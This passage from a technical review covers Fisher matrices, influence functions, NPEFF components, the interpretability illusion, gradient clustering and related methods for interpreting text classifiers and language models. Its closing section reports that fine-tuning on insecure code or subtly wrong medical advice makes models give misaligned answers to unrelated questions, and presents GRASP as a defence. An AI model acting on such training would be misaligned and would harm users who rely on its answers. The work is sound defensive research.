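In the toy model, four of the eight PEFs have 0.1875 in the entry for "good" and the other four have zero there. Their average is 0.09375, the same as the Hessian entry in the influence calculation. The two agree because the second derivative of one example's loss has two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta\, \ell = F(x) + \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\, \nabla^2_\theta z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, and $t_k$ is 1 for the given label and 0 otherwise. The second part multiplies the model's errors by the curvature of the class scores. The toy model's scores are linear in its weights, so the second part is zero and the Hessian equals the average PEF.

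BERT's scores are nonlinear in its parameters, so the average PEF equals the Gauss–Newton matrix but not the Hessian. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove an upper limit on the distance between the two matrices that shrinks with the model's errors and reaches zero if the model fits every training example perfectly. Even without a perfect fit, the errors would average to zero if the labels followed the model's predicted probabilities, so the PEF is the Hessian one would expect under those probabilities.

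Hong and colleagues describe two other cases in which the difference is small. In extremely wide networks, the scores remain almost linear in the parameters throughout training. In networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix agree within each layer but can differ in the terms that link layers. The second case doesn't include BERT, because its activation function is smooth. For a fine-tuned BERT, the difference should come mainly from badly fitted examples, including mislabelled ones, because their errors stay large.

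A small difference between the matrices can greatly affect influence scores. In Hong and colleagues' eight-layer network, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused most of the drop in LDS after 10 epochs, but only 3.5% of the total error in approximating the curvature.

The average PEF also explains the formula that influence functions use for networks like BERT. Replacing each KL divergence in Grosse and colleagues' minimisation problem with its approximation, and writing $\bar F$ for the average PEF, gives

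$$\min_\delta \; \frac12\,\delta^\top \bar F\, \delta + \epsilon\, g_m^\top \delta + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = -\epsilon\,(\bar F + \lambda I)^{-1} g_m$$

Multiplying this parameter change by the test gradient gives the damped influence function, up to sign. When the average PEF replaces the Hessian, steps are smaller in parameter directions that would change more predictions.

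Averaging PEFs discards the structure that Fisher decompositions are meant to find. The toy model's average PEF is 0.09375 times the identity matrix, so it treats all directions alike. Suppose instead that four PEFs had their only nonzero eigenvalue, 0.1875, along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and the other four had it along $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The average would be the same, even though four examples would depend on the sum of the two weights and four on their difference, rather than on each weight separately.

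### Other matrices called Fisher

In machine learning, "the Fisher matrix" usually means the average over a dataset. Several related matrices have similar names:

| Matrix | Examples | Labels | Derivatives with respect to |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEF | one | all, weighted by the model's probabilities | parameters |
| Average Fisher | a dataset | all, weighted by the model's probabilities | parameters |
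| Empirical Fisher | a dataset | the given label only | parameters |
| Diagonal PEF | one | all, weighted by the model's probabilities | parameters, ignoring links between them |
| Embedding Fisher | one | all, weighted by the model's probabilities | input vectors |
| Activation Fisher | one | all, weighted by the model's probabilities | vectors inside the network |

The empirical Fisher is the average of $g_m g_m^\top$, where $g_m$ is the loss gradient for the given label. Kunstner and colleagues warn that many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix labeled "average Fisher" in the table. In the toy model, each positive "good" review contributes 0.0625 to the empirical Fisher and the negative one contributes 0.5625, while each has a PEF entry of 0.1875. The four contributions also average 0.1875, but only because the fitted probability matches the share of positive labels. If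 the model instead gave "good" reviews a 0.9 probability of being positive, the average Fisher would be 0.09 and the empirical Fisher would be 0.21.

For a single example in a two-class task, the empirical Fisher equals the per-example Fisher (PEF) multiplied by $(1-q)/q$, where $q$ is the probability the model assigns to the given label. It is 99 times too small at $q = 0.99$ and nine times too large at $q = 0.1$. The empirical Fisher therefore gives too much weight to badly fitted examples, which also dominate many influence rankings.

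Kunstner and colleagues show that the average true and empirical Fisher matrices converge at the minimum if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has enough data for its size. High accuracy isn't sufficient. In their logistic regression examples, the matrices agreed for a model with 73% accuracy but disagreed for models with at least 85%, because those models' assumptions about the data were wrong. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also concludes that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. Saving computation is a weak reason to use it, since sampling one label from the model's probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same number of gradients.

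The diagonal PEF stores one number per parameter, regardless of the number of classes. Matena and Raffel used it for an image classifier with 1,000 classes, where storing one row per class would take too much space. However, it ignores interactions between parameters. For the review "good but dull", the toy model's positive probability is 0.5, and all four entries of the PEF are 0.25. Raising the weight of "good" and lowering that of "dull" by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged. The full PEF correctly implies this, but the diagonal PEF predicts a change. If both weights rise equally, the diagonal PEF predicts half the divergence that the full PEF does.

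### Fisher matrices over word vectors and activations

If $J$ contains derivatives with respect to the token embeddings instead of the parameters, $J^\top S J$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in the input. In *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used the largest eigenvalue of this matrix to measure how fragile a prediction is. They sampled 1,000 Yelp reviews and repeatedly replaced 10% to 20% of the words in each with words that have similar vectors.

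The eigenvalue's correlation with the share of replacements that flipped the prediction was 0.30 for a convolutional network and 0.38 for both FastText and an LSTM. Linear correlations of this size explain only 9% to 14% of the variation between reviews. A close match would be surprising, because the matrix describes very small changes, while replacing several words is a large, discrete one. Part of the correlation may reflect the model's uncertainty, because $S$ shrinks as the model becomes more confident, and a nearly undecided prediction is easy to flip anyway.

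A Fisher matrix built from derivatives with respect to the network's internal vectors shows which changes to those vectors affect the output. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed this matrix for GPT-2 Small, whose internal vectors have 768 entries. The eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so most directions hardly affect the next-token prediction. The rank limit of $C-1$ doesn't explain this concentration, because GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens. In a three-class BERT classifier, the same matrix would have a rank of at most two in every layer.

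Distance between internal vectors is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the prediction changes. In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) tested this by pairing a paraphrase of a sentence with an edit that changed its meaning, choosing pairs that moved the model's internal vector by nearly the same distance. Across four language models, the edit changed the prediction at least twice as much as the paraphrase in 5.8% to 24.1% of pairs, measured by KL divergence. They didn't count pairs in which the paraphrase had the larger effect, so the share of pairs with very different effects may be higher.

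## What the components of text classifiers represent

Matena and Raffel's method, non-negative per-example Fisher factorization (NPEFF), approximates the scaled PEF of each text as a sum of matrices that all the texts share, each multiplied by a coefficient that can't be negative. Each shared matrix is a component. For text classifiers, it is the outer product of one direction in parameter space with itself, and a text's coefficient shows how much the text uses it. The factorization doesn't determine what a component means, so researchers read its top examples, the texts with the largest coefficients, and look for something they have in common.

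### Components of fine-tuned BERT classifiers

In 2023, Matena and Raffel factored two fine-tuned BERT classifiers. They learned 512 components for an MNLI model, using sentence pairs from SNLI, and 256 for a QQP model. In the top examples for one QQP component, the two questions differ only in a place name. In those for one MNLI component, the hypothesis adds a detail that the premise doesn't support. Both themes concern a relation between two texts, and both are relevant to the label, because questions about different cities are rarely duplicates and an unsupported detail usually makes a pair neutral. Components of the image classifier in the same study corresponded to colours and shapes, such as those of school buses and zebras.

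A later version of the work used 500,000 SNLI pairs and 8,192 components for a BERT model trained on MNLI, and left out the embedding table. In the top examples for one component, every premise mentions a blue shirt and every hypothesis gives the shirt another colour. One premise describes a child in a blue shirt running through sand, and its hypothesis is "The child's shirt is black." The pairs also share ordinary words such as "shirt", so the top examples alone don't show whether the component represents conflicting colours in general or only shirts.

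Matena and Raffel then checked how often all of a component's top 16 pairs had the same label. The model's predicted labels were the same for all 16 pairs in 75.7% of the components, and the true labels were the same in 47.6%. Misclassifications could produce this gap even if the components aren't faulty. If the model had an independent 95% chance of classifying each pair correctly, it would get all 16 right only 44% of the time.

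The pattern also held for new pairs. Matena and Raffel learned 4,096 components from half of the data and computed their coefficients on the other half. Of the components whose top examples shared a prediction in the first half, 92.6% shared the same prediction in the second. The figure for true labels was 70.0%, and no component switched from one label to another. The components therefore apply beyond the pairs used to find them, though the new pairs were also photo captions.

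### A transformer with known rules

Nobody knows which rules a trained BERT uses, so researchers can't check their interpretation of a component's top examples against those rules. Matena and Raffel therefore also factored a transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a program with known rules. Thirty of the 32 components matched a concept in the program, as did 92 of 128 in a larger factorization.

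This result supports inferring what a component represents from its top examples, at least in a favourable case. The case is favourable because a compiler gives each step of the program its own place in the network, whereas training can spread a rule over many parameters that also serve other purposes. The share of matching components fell from 94% to 72% as the number of components grew, so a larger decomposition is not necessarily more faithful.

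In trained models, too, what a component appears to mean depends partly on how many components are used. Matena and Raffel found that a general component tends to split into several more specific ones as the number of components increases. On SST-2, 85.9% of the specific components kept the predicted label of the general component they came from, compared with only 47.1% on a task with 151 classes.

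### Searching for faulty heuristics

If components correspond to rules, some should correspond to bad rules. Matena and Raffel looked for these in the MNLI model by learning additional components specialised to its mistakes. The model had misclassified most of the top examples in 41% of the specialised components, compared with 4.3% (about 22) of the 512 original components.

Changing the model's parameters along the directions of suspect components, in an attempt to repair it, raised accuracy by 0.5% or more in only 4 of 48 cases. NPEFF thus helped find groups of similar mistakes for a developer to inspect, but rarely provided a way to correct them.

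One likely reason is that a component's direction shows which parameter changes the predictions are sensitive to, but not which parameter values would make them correct. The Fisher matrix doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, and it doesn't contain the true label. A change can disrupt a bad rule without replacing it with a better one. Even the four successes are weak evidence of a repaired rule, since merely shifting the model's balance between labels could produce a gain of that size.

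### Prompted models in the 2026 experiments

Matena and Raffel (2026) experiment on prompted language models, not fine-tuned classifiers. Their main model is SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters. For SST-2, the prompt is the word "Review", the sentence and the word "Sentiment". They compare the model's next-token probabilities for the first tokens of "Negative" and "Positive", rescaled to sum to 1. The model has no classification head and was not trained on the labels. It classifies 63.8% of the sentences correctly, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa models mentioned earlier reach about 95%.

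The other tasks use Yahoo Answers, CLINC150 and TriviaQA. For Yahoo Answers, the model sorts questions into ten topics. For CLINC150, it sorts requests to a digital assistant into 151 intents, such as asking for the weather or reporting a lost card. For TriviaQA, it answers quiz questions by choosing from its whole vocabulary.

Matena and Raffel tested whether the components have recognisable themes by showing people groups of five texts. Half of the groups were the top examples of a component, and half were random texts. Two people rated each group, as did a language model, Gemini 3. The table counts a rating of "maybe" as finding a theme.

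| Task | Raters | Components with a theme | Random groups with a theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | people | 78% | 3% |
| Yahoo Answers | Gemini | 96% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | people | 90% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | Gemini | 88% | 0% |

The human raters agreed with each other on 89% of the Yahoo groups and 93% of the TriviaQA groups. The top examples clearly have more in common than random texts do. But the study covered only 50 of the 2,048 components per task, so the 78% figure has a standard error of about six percentage points.

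A recognisable theme can also be shallow. Among ten randomly chosen SST-2 components, one groups remarks about a film's running time and another groups phrases containing the word "cliché". The top examples of a third include three overlapping fragments of the same sentence about urban life and class warfare. SST-2 contains many such fragments, which make a group look coherent without showing that the component applies beyond one review.

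### Shared predictions and shared labels

Matena and Raffel also looked for evidence that a component can be one of several factors behind a prediction. They counted the components whose top 16 examples all received the same prediction, and those whose top 16 examples all had the same true label but not the same prediction. A component of the second kind contains information about the correct answer that other factors can override.

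NPEFF was compared with five alternatives. G-NPEFF applies the same factorization to the gradient of the predicted label. Gradient clustering assigns each text to a single group. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a few active features at a time. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions of variation, was applied separately to the gradients and to the internal vectors. Each cell gives the percentage of the first kind, then of the second. TriviaQA has no fixed set of labels.

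| Task | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clustering | Sparse autoencoder | SVD of gradients | SVD of internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.1 / 15.0 | 69.5 / 14.6 | 100 / 0 | 10.2 / 1.0 | 19.9 / 1.4 | 11.3 / 0.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | 35.7 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 0.3 | 99.9 / 0 | 6.3 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |
| CLINC150 | 22.9 / 20.5 | 87.1 / 1.8 | 96.9 / 0 | 3.5 / 6.3 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0 |
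| TriviaQA | 27.4 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

Gradient clustering mostly reproduces the model's predictions. The sparse autoencoder rarely does, which Matena and Raffel attribute to internal vectors containing a lot of information that doesn't affect the prediction. NPEFF falls in between and has the most components of the second kind on every task with labels.

Those components are hard to explain by chance. If labels were evenly split between two classes, 16 random sentences would all have the same label about once in 33,000 draws. Overlapping fragments make this more likely, but the same advantage appears on CLINC150, which has 151 possible labels. The first count is harder to interpret. Matena and Raffel expect a method that recovers several factors per prediction to produce some components with a shared prediction and some without, but a component that fits noise would also lack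 a shared prediction.

The second count depends on the model making mistakes. In a fine-tuned classifier with 95% accuracy, predictions almost always match the true labels, so few components could share one without the other. A low count would not mean that the classifier's predictions depend on single factors, so this measure can't show how well NPEFF works on an accurate BERT classifier.

### Why gradients suffice for two classes only

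NPEFF and G-NPEFF give almost the same results on SST-2 but very different results on other datasets. SST-2 has two classes, and with two classes a scaled Fisher matrix equals the scaled outer product of the gradient with itself, as shown earlier, so both methods factor the same matrices. With more classes, the results differ because of texts that receive different predictions.

Suppose that a model with $C$ classes gives its predicted class $k$ the probability $a$ and divides the rest evenly. The gradient of the predicted label's log-probability then enters the head through the vector

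$$e_k - p = (1-a)\Big(e_k - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq k} e_j\Big)$$

Take a second text with the same summary vector and the same probability $a$, but for a different predicted class. The cosine of the two head gradients is $-1/(C-1)$. G-NPEFF factors their outer products, so what matters is the square:

$$\text{overlap of gradients} = \frac{1}{(C-1)^2}$$

The overlap is 1 with two classes and 1/81 with ten. One component cannot represent two matrices that hardly overlap, so G-NPEFF ends up sorting texts by predicted class.

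The Fisher matrix also contains the contrasts between the other classes, through the matrix $S = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ described earlier. Let $q = (1-a)/(C-1)$ be the probability of each remaining class. $S$ then has the eigenvalue $aCq$ for the contrast between the predicted class and the rest, and the eigenvalue $q$ for each of the other $C-2$ contrasts. With $m = aC - 1$, the cosine between the two texts' matrices is

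$$\text{overlap of Fisher matrices} = \frac{(C-1) + 2m + m^2/(C-1)^2}{(C-2) + (m+1)^2}$$

For $a = 0.5$, the values are as follows.

| Classes | Overlap of gradients | Overlap of Fisher matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.52 |
| 151 | 0.00004 | 0.05 |

Two questions about losing weight, one classified as health and the other as sports, can therefore share an NPEFF component much more easily than a G-NPEFF component. The calculation covers only the head and assumes evenly divided probabilities, but it explains the direction of the results. It also suggests that the methods would differ even on a three-class task such as MNLI.

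The advantage of the full matrix shrinks as the model becomes more certain. At $a = 0.9$, the overlap for ten classes falls from 0.52 to 0.29. Matena and Raffel therefore recommend gradients when there are few classes or when most predictions are nearly certain. Gradients also take less computation. On one graphics card, computing the Fisher matrix for a Yahoo question took 3.5 seconds, while computing the gradient took 0.4 seconds.

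### A classifier built from components

On SST-2, the prompted model often predicts the wrong sentiment, even though many of its components have top examples that all share the same true label. Matena and Raffel used those components to build a new classifier. A component votes for a label if at least 12 of its top 16 examples have that label, and its coefficient for a given sentence determines the weight of its vote.

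The component classifier reached an accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 63.8% for the prompted model. The same procedure with gradient clusters reached 84.8%. Matena and Raffel also tried placing labelled examples in the prompt (in-context learning). With the best of 50 random sets of six examples, the model's accuracy was 91.6%. The component classifier made the same prediction as the six-example prompt for 89.0% of sentences. Matena and Raffel conclude that much of the benefit of the six examples comes from adapting the model to the format of the task, since the component classifier adds no new behaviour to the model.

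The accuracy shows that the model already distinguished positive from negative reviews internally. It is weaker evidence about how in-context learning works, because the component classifier uses the true labels of up to 8,192 top examples, far more than six. Much of the agreement is also expected from the accuracies alone, since two classifiers this accurate would agree on 82% of sentences if their errors were independent. For the gradient clusters, the actual agreement of 86.3% exceeds the expected 79% by about as much as it does for the component classifier.

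### Editing texts to test a theme

A component's theme is a hypothesis about which texts will have high coefficients, and it can be tested on new texts. Matena and Raffel did this for two components. The top 128 examples of one SST-2 component mostly praise a director's or actor's work. The classifier predicted positive sentiment for all of them, and 106 mention a person by name. A language model then rewrote the sentences, once to make them negative and once to remove the names.

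| Version of the 128 sentences | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 |
| Names removed | 0.094 |
| Sentiment made negative | 0.014 |

These edits support the theme, because removing either part of it lowers the coefficient. But Matena and Raffel also wrote new sentences that fully fit the theme and had coefficients of zero, including one praising Tarantino's direction and one praising Streep's acting. Another of these sentences had a coefficient of zero, although its first half alone had a coefficient of 0.120. Praise for a film-maker is evidently typical of the component's top examples but not enough to produce a high coefficient.

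The other component came from the Yahoo questions, and its top examples are questions about someone's favourite thing, such as a favourite song by a particular band. Replacing "favorite" with "least favorite" lowered the average coefficient only from 0.259 to 0.196, while replacing it with "preferred" lowered it to 0.109, so the component follows the word more closely than its meaning. This makes sense because the model's task is to name a question's topic, and a question about someone's least favourite song is still about music.

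Several general questions, such as "What is your favorite song?", had a coefficient of zero. Two other components covered these questions, and adding a band's name made the coefficient positive. The inputs a component covers therefore depend on the other components available, and its top examples don't reveal these limits.

### The interpretability illusion

Top examples can also suggest a meaning that holds only for the dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT-base without fine-tuning and took the classification token's final vector for each. For each of the vector's 768 entries, which they call neurons, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values.

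The top sentences for neuron 221 suggest a clear meaning in each of three text sources, but the three meanings are unrelated, even though the model is the same. The top Quora questions are about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages begin with a date and describe an event, and the top sentences from novels describe someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

Neuron 221 was not an exception. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random.

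| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of 768 neurons, had a pattern as often as those for single neurons. This further weakens the inference that a neuron represents a concept if its top sentences share a pattern, because there is no reason to expect an arbitrary mixture to represent one.

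Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The top sentences in any direction tend to be near each other, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Annotators also differed in how often they saw patterns, with one finding them in 56% of the sets and another in 92%.

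Some directions keep a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a word's frequency steadily rises or falls as a neuron's activation increases. It did for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets. The 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, but most relationships found in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

The same problem could affect NPEFF. As controls, Matena and Raffel showed their raters random texts, but not the top examples of random directions in parameter space. Their result therefore shows only that top examples resemble each other, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same for directions without any special role. The test on held-out SNLI pairs doesn't settle the matter either, because the illusion appears when the kind of text changes. Coefficients can be computed for any text once the components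 are known, so researchers could apply the components found in SNLI's photo captions to MNLI's telephone calls and travel guides.

Recent work on sparse autoencoders has found similar difficulties. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that a feature can respond to several kinds of input, and that its description depends on which kind appears among the top examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. They ran this test on two general collections of web text, Pile and C4. The ten best-scoring features on one collection and the ten best on the other overlapped only 0.68 times as much as expected by chance.

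Van der Ben and colleagues found that the average score in one of their two models stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four collections, even though the scores of individual features changed. They also found almost no agreement between the scores from two random draws of examples from the same collection. Similarly, NPEFF components could have high average ratings even if the ratings of single components depend on the chosen texts. Matena and Raffel report that the share of components with a common prediction hardly changes between random seeds, but the components themselves change more. For 512 SST-2 components, the coefficients of matched components from two seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.61.

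### How far perturbations answer the objection

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) objects that top examples give only a correlational explanation of what activates part of a network. Matena and Raffel go further by perturbing the model along a component's direction. The table gives the KL ratio, the average KL divergence on the component's top 16 examples divided by the average on random examples.

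| Method | SST-2 | Yahoo Answers | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Across five random seeds, NPEFF's ratio on CLINC150 ranged from 9.4 to 21.6, too widely for its lead over gradient clustering to mean much. The range on SST-2 was narrower, from 13.2 to 16.5, and the lead is clear. The ratio reached 37.0 for GPT-2 Medium on SST-2, 34.4 for GPT-2 Medium on Yahoo Answers, and 18.6 for the fine-tuned BERT model on SNLI.

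Part of this selectivity follows from how the top examples are chosen. A text has a high coefficient largely because its scaled Fisher matrix is aligned with the component's direction, and the same alignment makes the model's prediction for that text sensitive to a step in that direction. Even a step in a random direction would affect the texts most aligned with that direction more than others.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that the alignments of 60,000 scaled gradients with a random direction are normally distributed. The 16 best-aligned texts would then have about 15 times the average squared alignment. Unscaled Fisher matrices differ in size, so for them this figure must be multiplied by the ratio of the 16 texts' average norm to the average norm of all the texts.

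| Model and task | Norm ratio | Ratio expected for a random direction | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, SST-2 | 0.82 | about 12 | 16.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium, SST-2 | 0.93 | about 14 | 37.0 |
| BERT, 500,000 SNLI pairs | 0.072 | about 1.4 | 18.6 |

Real gradients overlap, which would lower the expected ratios. Matena and Raffel also took finite steps, tried each direction with both signs, and kept the higher ratio. The comparison is approximate, then, but it suggests that the SmolLM2 result on SST-2 is weak evidence and the BERT result much stronger. BERT's top examples were far less sensitive to parameter changes in general than random pairs, yet the perturbations affected them much more. Measuring the ratio for random directions would replace this estimate with a proper control.

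Even a high ratio doesn't confirm a theme. If a direction had one theme in photo captions and another in telephone calls, a step along it could strongly affect the top examples in both, and both tests would succeed. The perturbations show that the direction matters for these texts, but not that the theme a reader notices is the reason. Matena and Raffel acknowledge that their experiments "fall short of proving that the model implements particular algorithms".

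A stricter test would apply the perturbation to texts chosen by theme instead of by coefficient. For the shirt component, these could be new pairs with conflicting shirt colours, the same pairs with matching colours, and pairs with conflicting car or house colours. If the component represents conflicting colours, the perturbation should affect the first and third groups more than the second.

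## Shared directions and interactions in the training data

An NPEFF component describes a sensitivity that many texts share, but it doesn't show which training examples produced it. Influence scores identify training examples one at a time, but a classifier may learn that "dull" is negative from hundreds of reviews, none of which matters much alone. Several methods therefore group training examples whose gradients would change the parameters in similar ways.

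### Clustering gradients

Gradient clustering grew out of a hypothesis about how language models improve with size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models acquire separate pieces of knowledge or skill, each of which is either learned or not. If a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's parameters should be similar. They scale each per-example gradient to length 1, giving $\hat g$, and turn the angle between two gradients into a similarity between 0 and 1:

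$$s_{ab} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(\hat g_a \cdot \hat g_b)$$

A standard clustering algorithm then divides the examples into groups with high similarity inside each group.

Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 tokens of held-out text by their gradients in a Pythia model with 19 million parameters outside the embeddings. They left out the embedding gradients, which are very large and may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. They used only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90%. Many of the 400 clusters were coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, but one contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

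Clustering assigns each example to one group, which assumes that one factor explains each prediction. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. In the toy model, a negative review reading "good but dull" has the gradient (0.5, 0.5) and a similarity of 0.75 both to the negative "good" review and to the negative "dull" ones, but clustering must put it in one group. The positive and negative "good" reviews depend on the same weight, but their similarity is 0, lower than the 0.5 between "good" and "dull".

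Even with one factor per example, the clusters can be inaccurate. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 known subtasks and clustered the gradients of a network that had learned it. Examples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the cluster sizes fell off more slowly than the true subtask sizes. The method also uses only confident, correct predictions, which is a drawback for text classifiers because it excludes the errors that most need explaining.

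### Gradient Atoms

Sparse dictionary learning can represent each example as a combination of several directions. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) applied this method to Gemma-3 4B, an instruction-tuned language model with four billion parameters, after fine-tuning the model with LoRA on 5,000 instructions and responses. The 136 LoRA matrices contain 2.2 million trainable parameters.

Rosser first computes the loss gradient of every training document. For each LoRA matrix, EK-FAC supplies directions $q$ and the curvature $\lambda_q$ along each of them. The method keeps the 50 directions with the highest curvature and rescales the gradient along each one:

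$$\tilde g_{i,q} = \frac{q^\top g_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_q + \epsilon}}$$

This leaves 6,800 numbers per document. Without the rescaling, a few directions of high curvature would dominate the result. The square root also connects the method to influence functions, because the dot product of two rescaled gradients is

$$\tilde g_a^\top \tilde g_b = \sum_q \frac{(q^\top g_a)(q^\top g_b)}{\lambda_q + \epsilon}$$

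which is the damped influence score of one document on the other, restricted to the directions kept. In the toy model without damping, the gradient −0.25 of a positive "good" review becomes −0.816, and its square is the score of 0.667 from the influence calculation.

Rosser then scales each vector to length 1 and approximates it as a sum of 500 shared directions, the atoms $d_j$:

$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

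A penalty on the size of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ sets most of them to zero, and how many remain depends heavily on its strength. With a penalty of 0.01, the median atom drew on about 2,500 documents, half the dataset. With 0.1, the value Rosser chose, it drew on about 100, and with 1.0 every coefficient was zero.

The coherence score measures whether an atom's documents push the model the same way. It is the average cosine between the original gradients of the atom's top 20 documents, the set $S_j$:

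$$\text{coherence}(j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|(|S_j|-1)} \sum_{a \neq b \in S_j} \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 exceeded 0.1. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The top five were short factual questions (0.725), grammar editing (0.672), yes-or-no classification (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and classification into several categories (0.614). Another atom, for sentiment and other text classification, had a coherence of only 0.258.

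Rosser concludes that atoms capture types of task rather than topics. All the training examples in SST-2 belong to one task, so to be useful for studying a classifier trained on it, atoms would have to separate different ways of recognising sentiment, which this experiment didn't test. Rosser described the atoms by reading their top documents without comparing them with random sets, so the descriptions may reflect the interpretability illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

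The steering experiment provides stronger evidence. Rosser converted five atoms back into parameter changes and added them to the model at five strengths and with both signs. For each atom, Rosser used 100 prompts to measure how often a behaviour occurred, detecting it with simple text patterns.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
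| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is far too large to be chance. The smaller increases are weak evidence, because each is the best of ten settings on the same 100 prompts. The decreases could come from suppressing the specific behaviour or from damaging the model in general. At high strengths, the model steered with the yes-or-no atom stopped producing coherent text, and a damaged model will show less of almost any behaviour. Steering along random directions of the same length would have separated the two explanations. The bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest coherence scores in the test, so selecting atoms by coherence could discard the most useful ones.

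### Removing a direction that most examples share

If nearly all the fine-tuning examples have an unwanted property in common, their gradients may share a direction that teaches it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, developed a method called GRASP to find this direction without labels and keep the model from learning it. They assume that each example's gradient for a weight matrix is the sum of a spurious part and a task part:

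$$g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T, \qquad g_i^S = \alpha_i\, u v^\top, \quad \alpha_i > 0$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ are the same for every example, and only the strength $\alpha_i$ varies. The task part is assumed to be more varied, with an average $\mu_T$ spread evenly over $r$ directions. The spurious part must also be much stronger than the task part, on the argument that fine-tuning must change a model most where the data differ from its predictions.

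Under these assumptions, the spurious part dominates the total update. The update's leading singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$, which define its strongest single direction, then satisfy

$$|u_1^\top u|\,|v_1^\top v| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert \mu_T \rVert}{\bar\alpha \sqrt{r}} - \text{noise}$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength and the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If the spurious part is five times as strong as the task average and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 before noise.

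GRASP fine-tunes the model once with LoRA, records $u_1$ and $v_1$ for each matrix, and discards the result. It then fine-tunes again from the start, subtracting from every gradient $G$ its component along the recorded direction:

$$G \;\leftarrow\; G - (u_1^\top G\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The pre-trained weights stay as they are, so the model keeps whatever it already knew along that direction.

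Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets, all with models that generate text. One taught models to write insecure code, and another taught them to give subtly wrong medical advice. Training on either of these narrow harmful tasks can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third contained 3,407 Reddit posts on personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. The task score measures the share of insecure code the model was trained to write for the code dataset, how closely answers follow the intended style of advice for the medical dataset, and the financial content of answers for the Reddit dataset.

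| Fine-tuning data | Side effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice | misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Reddit finance | probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

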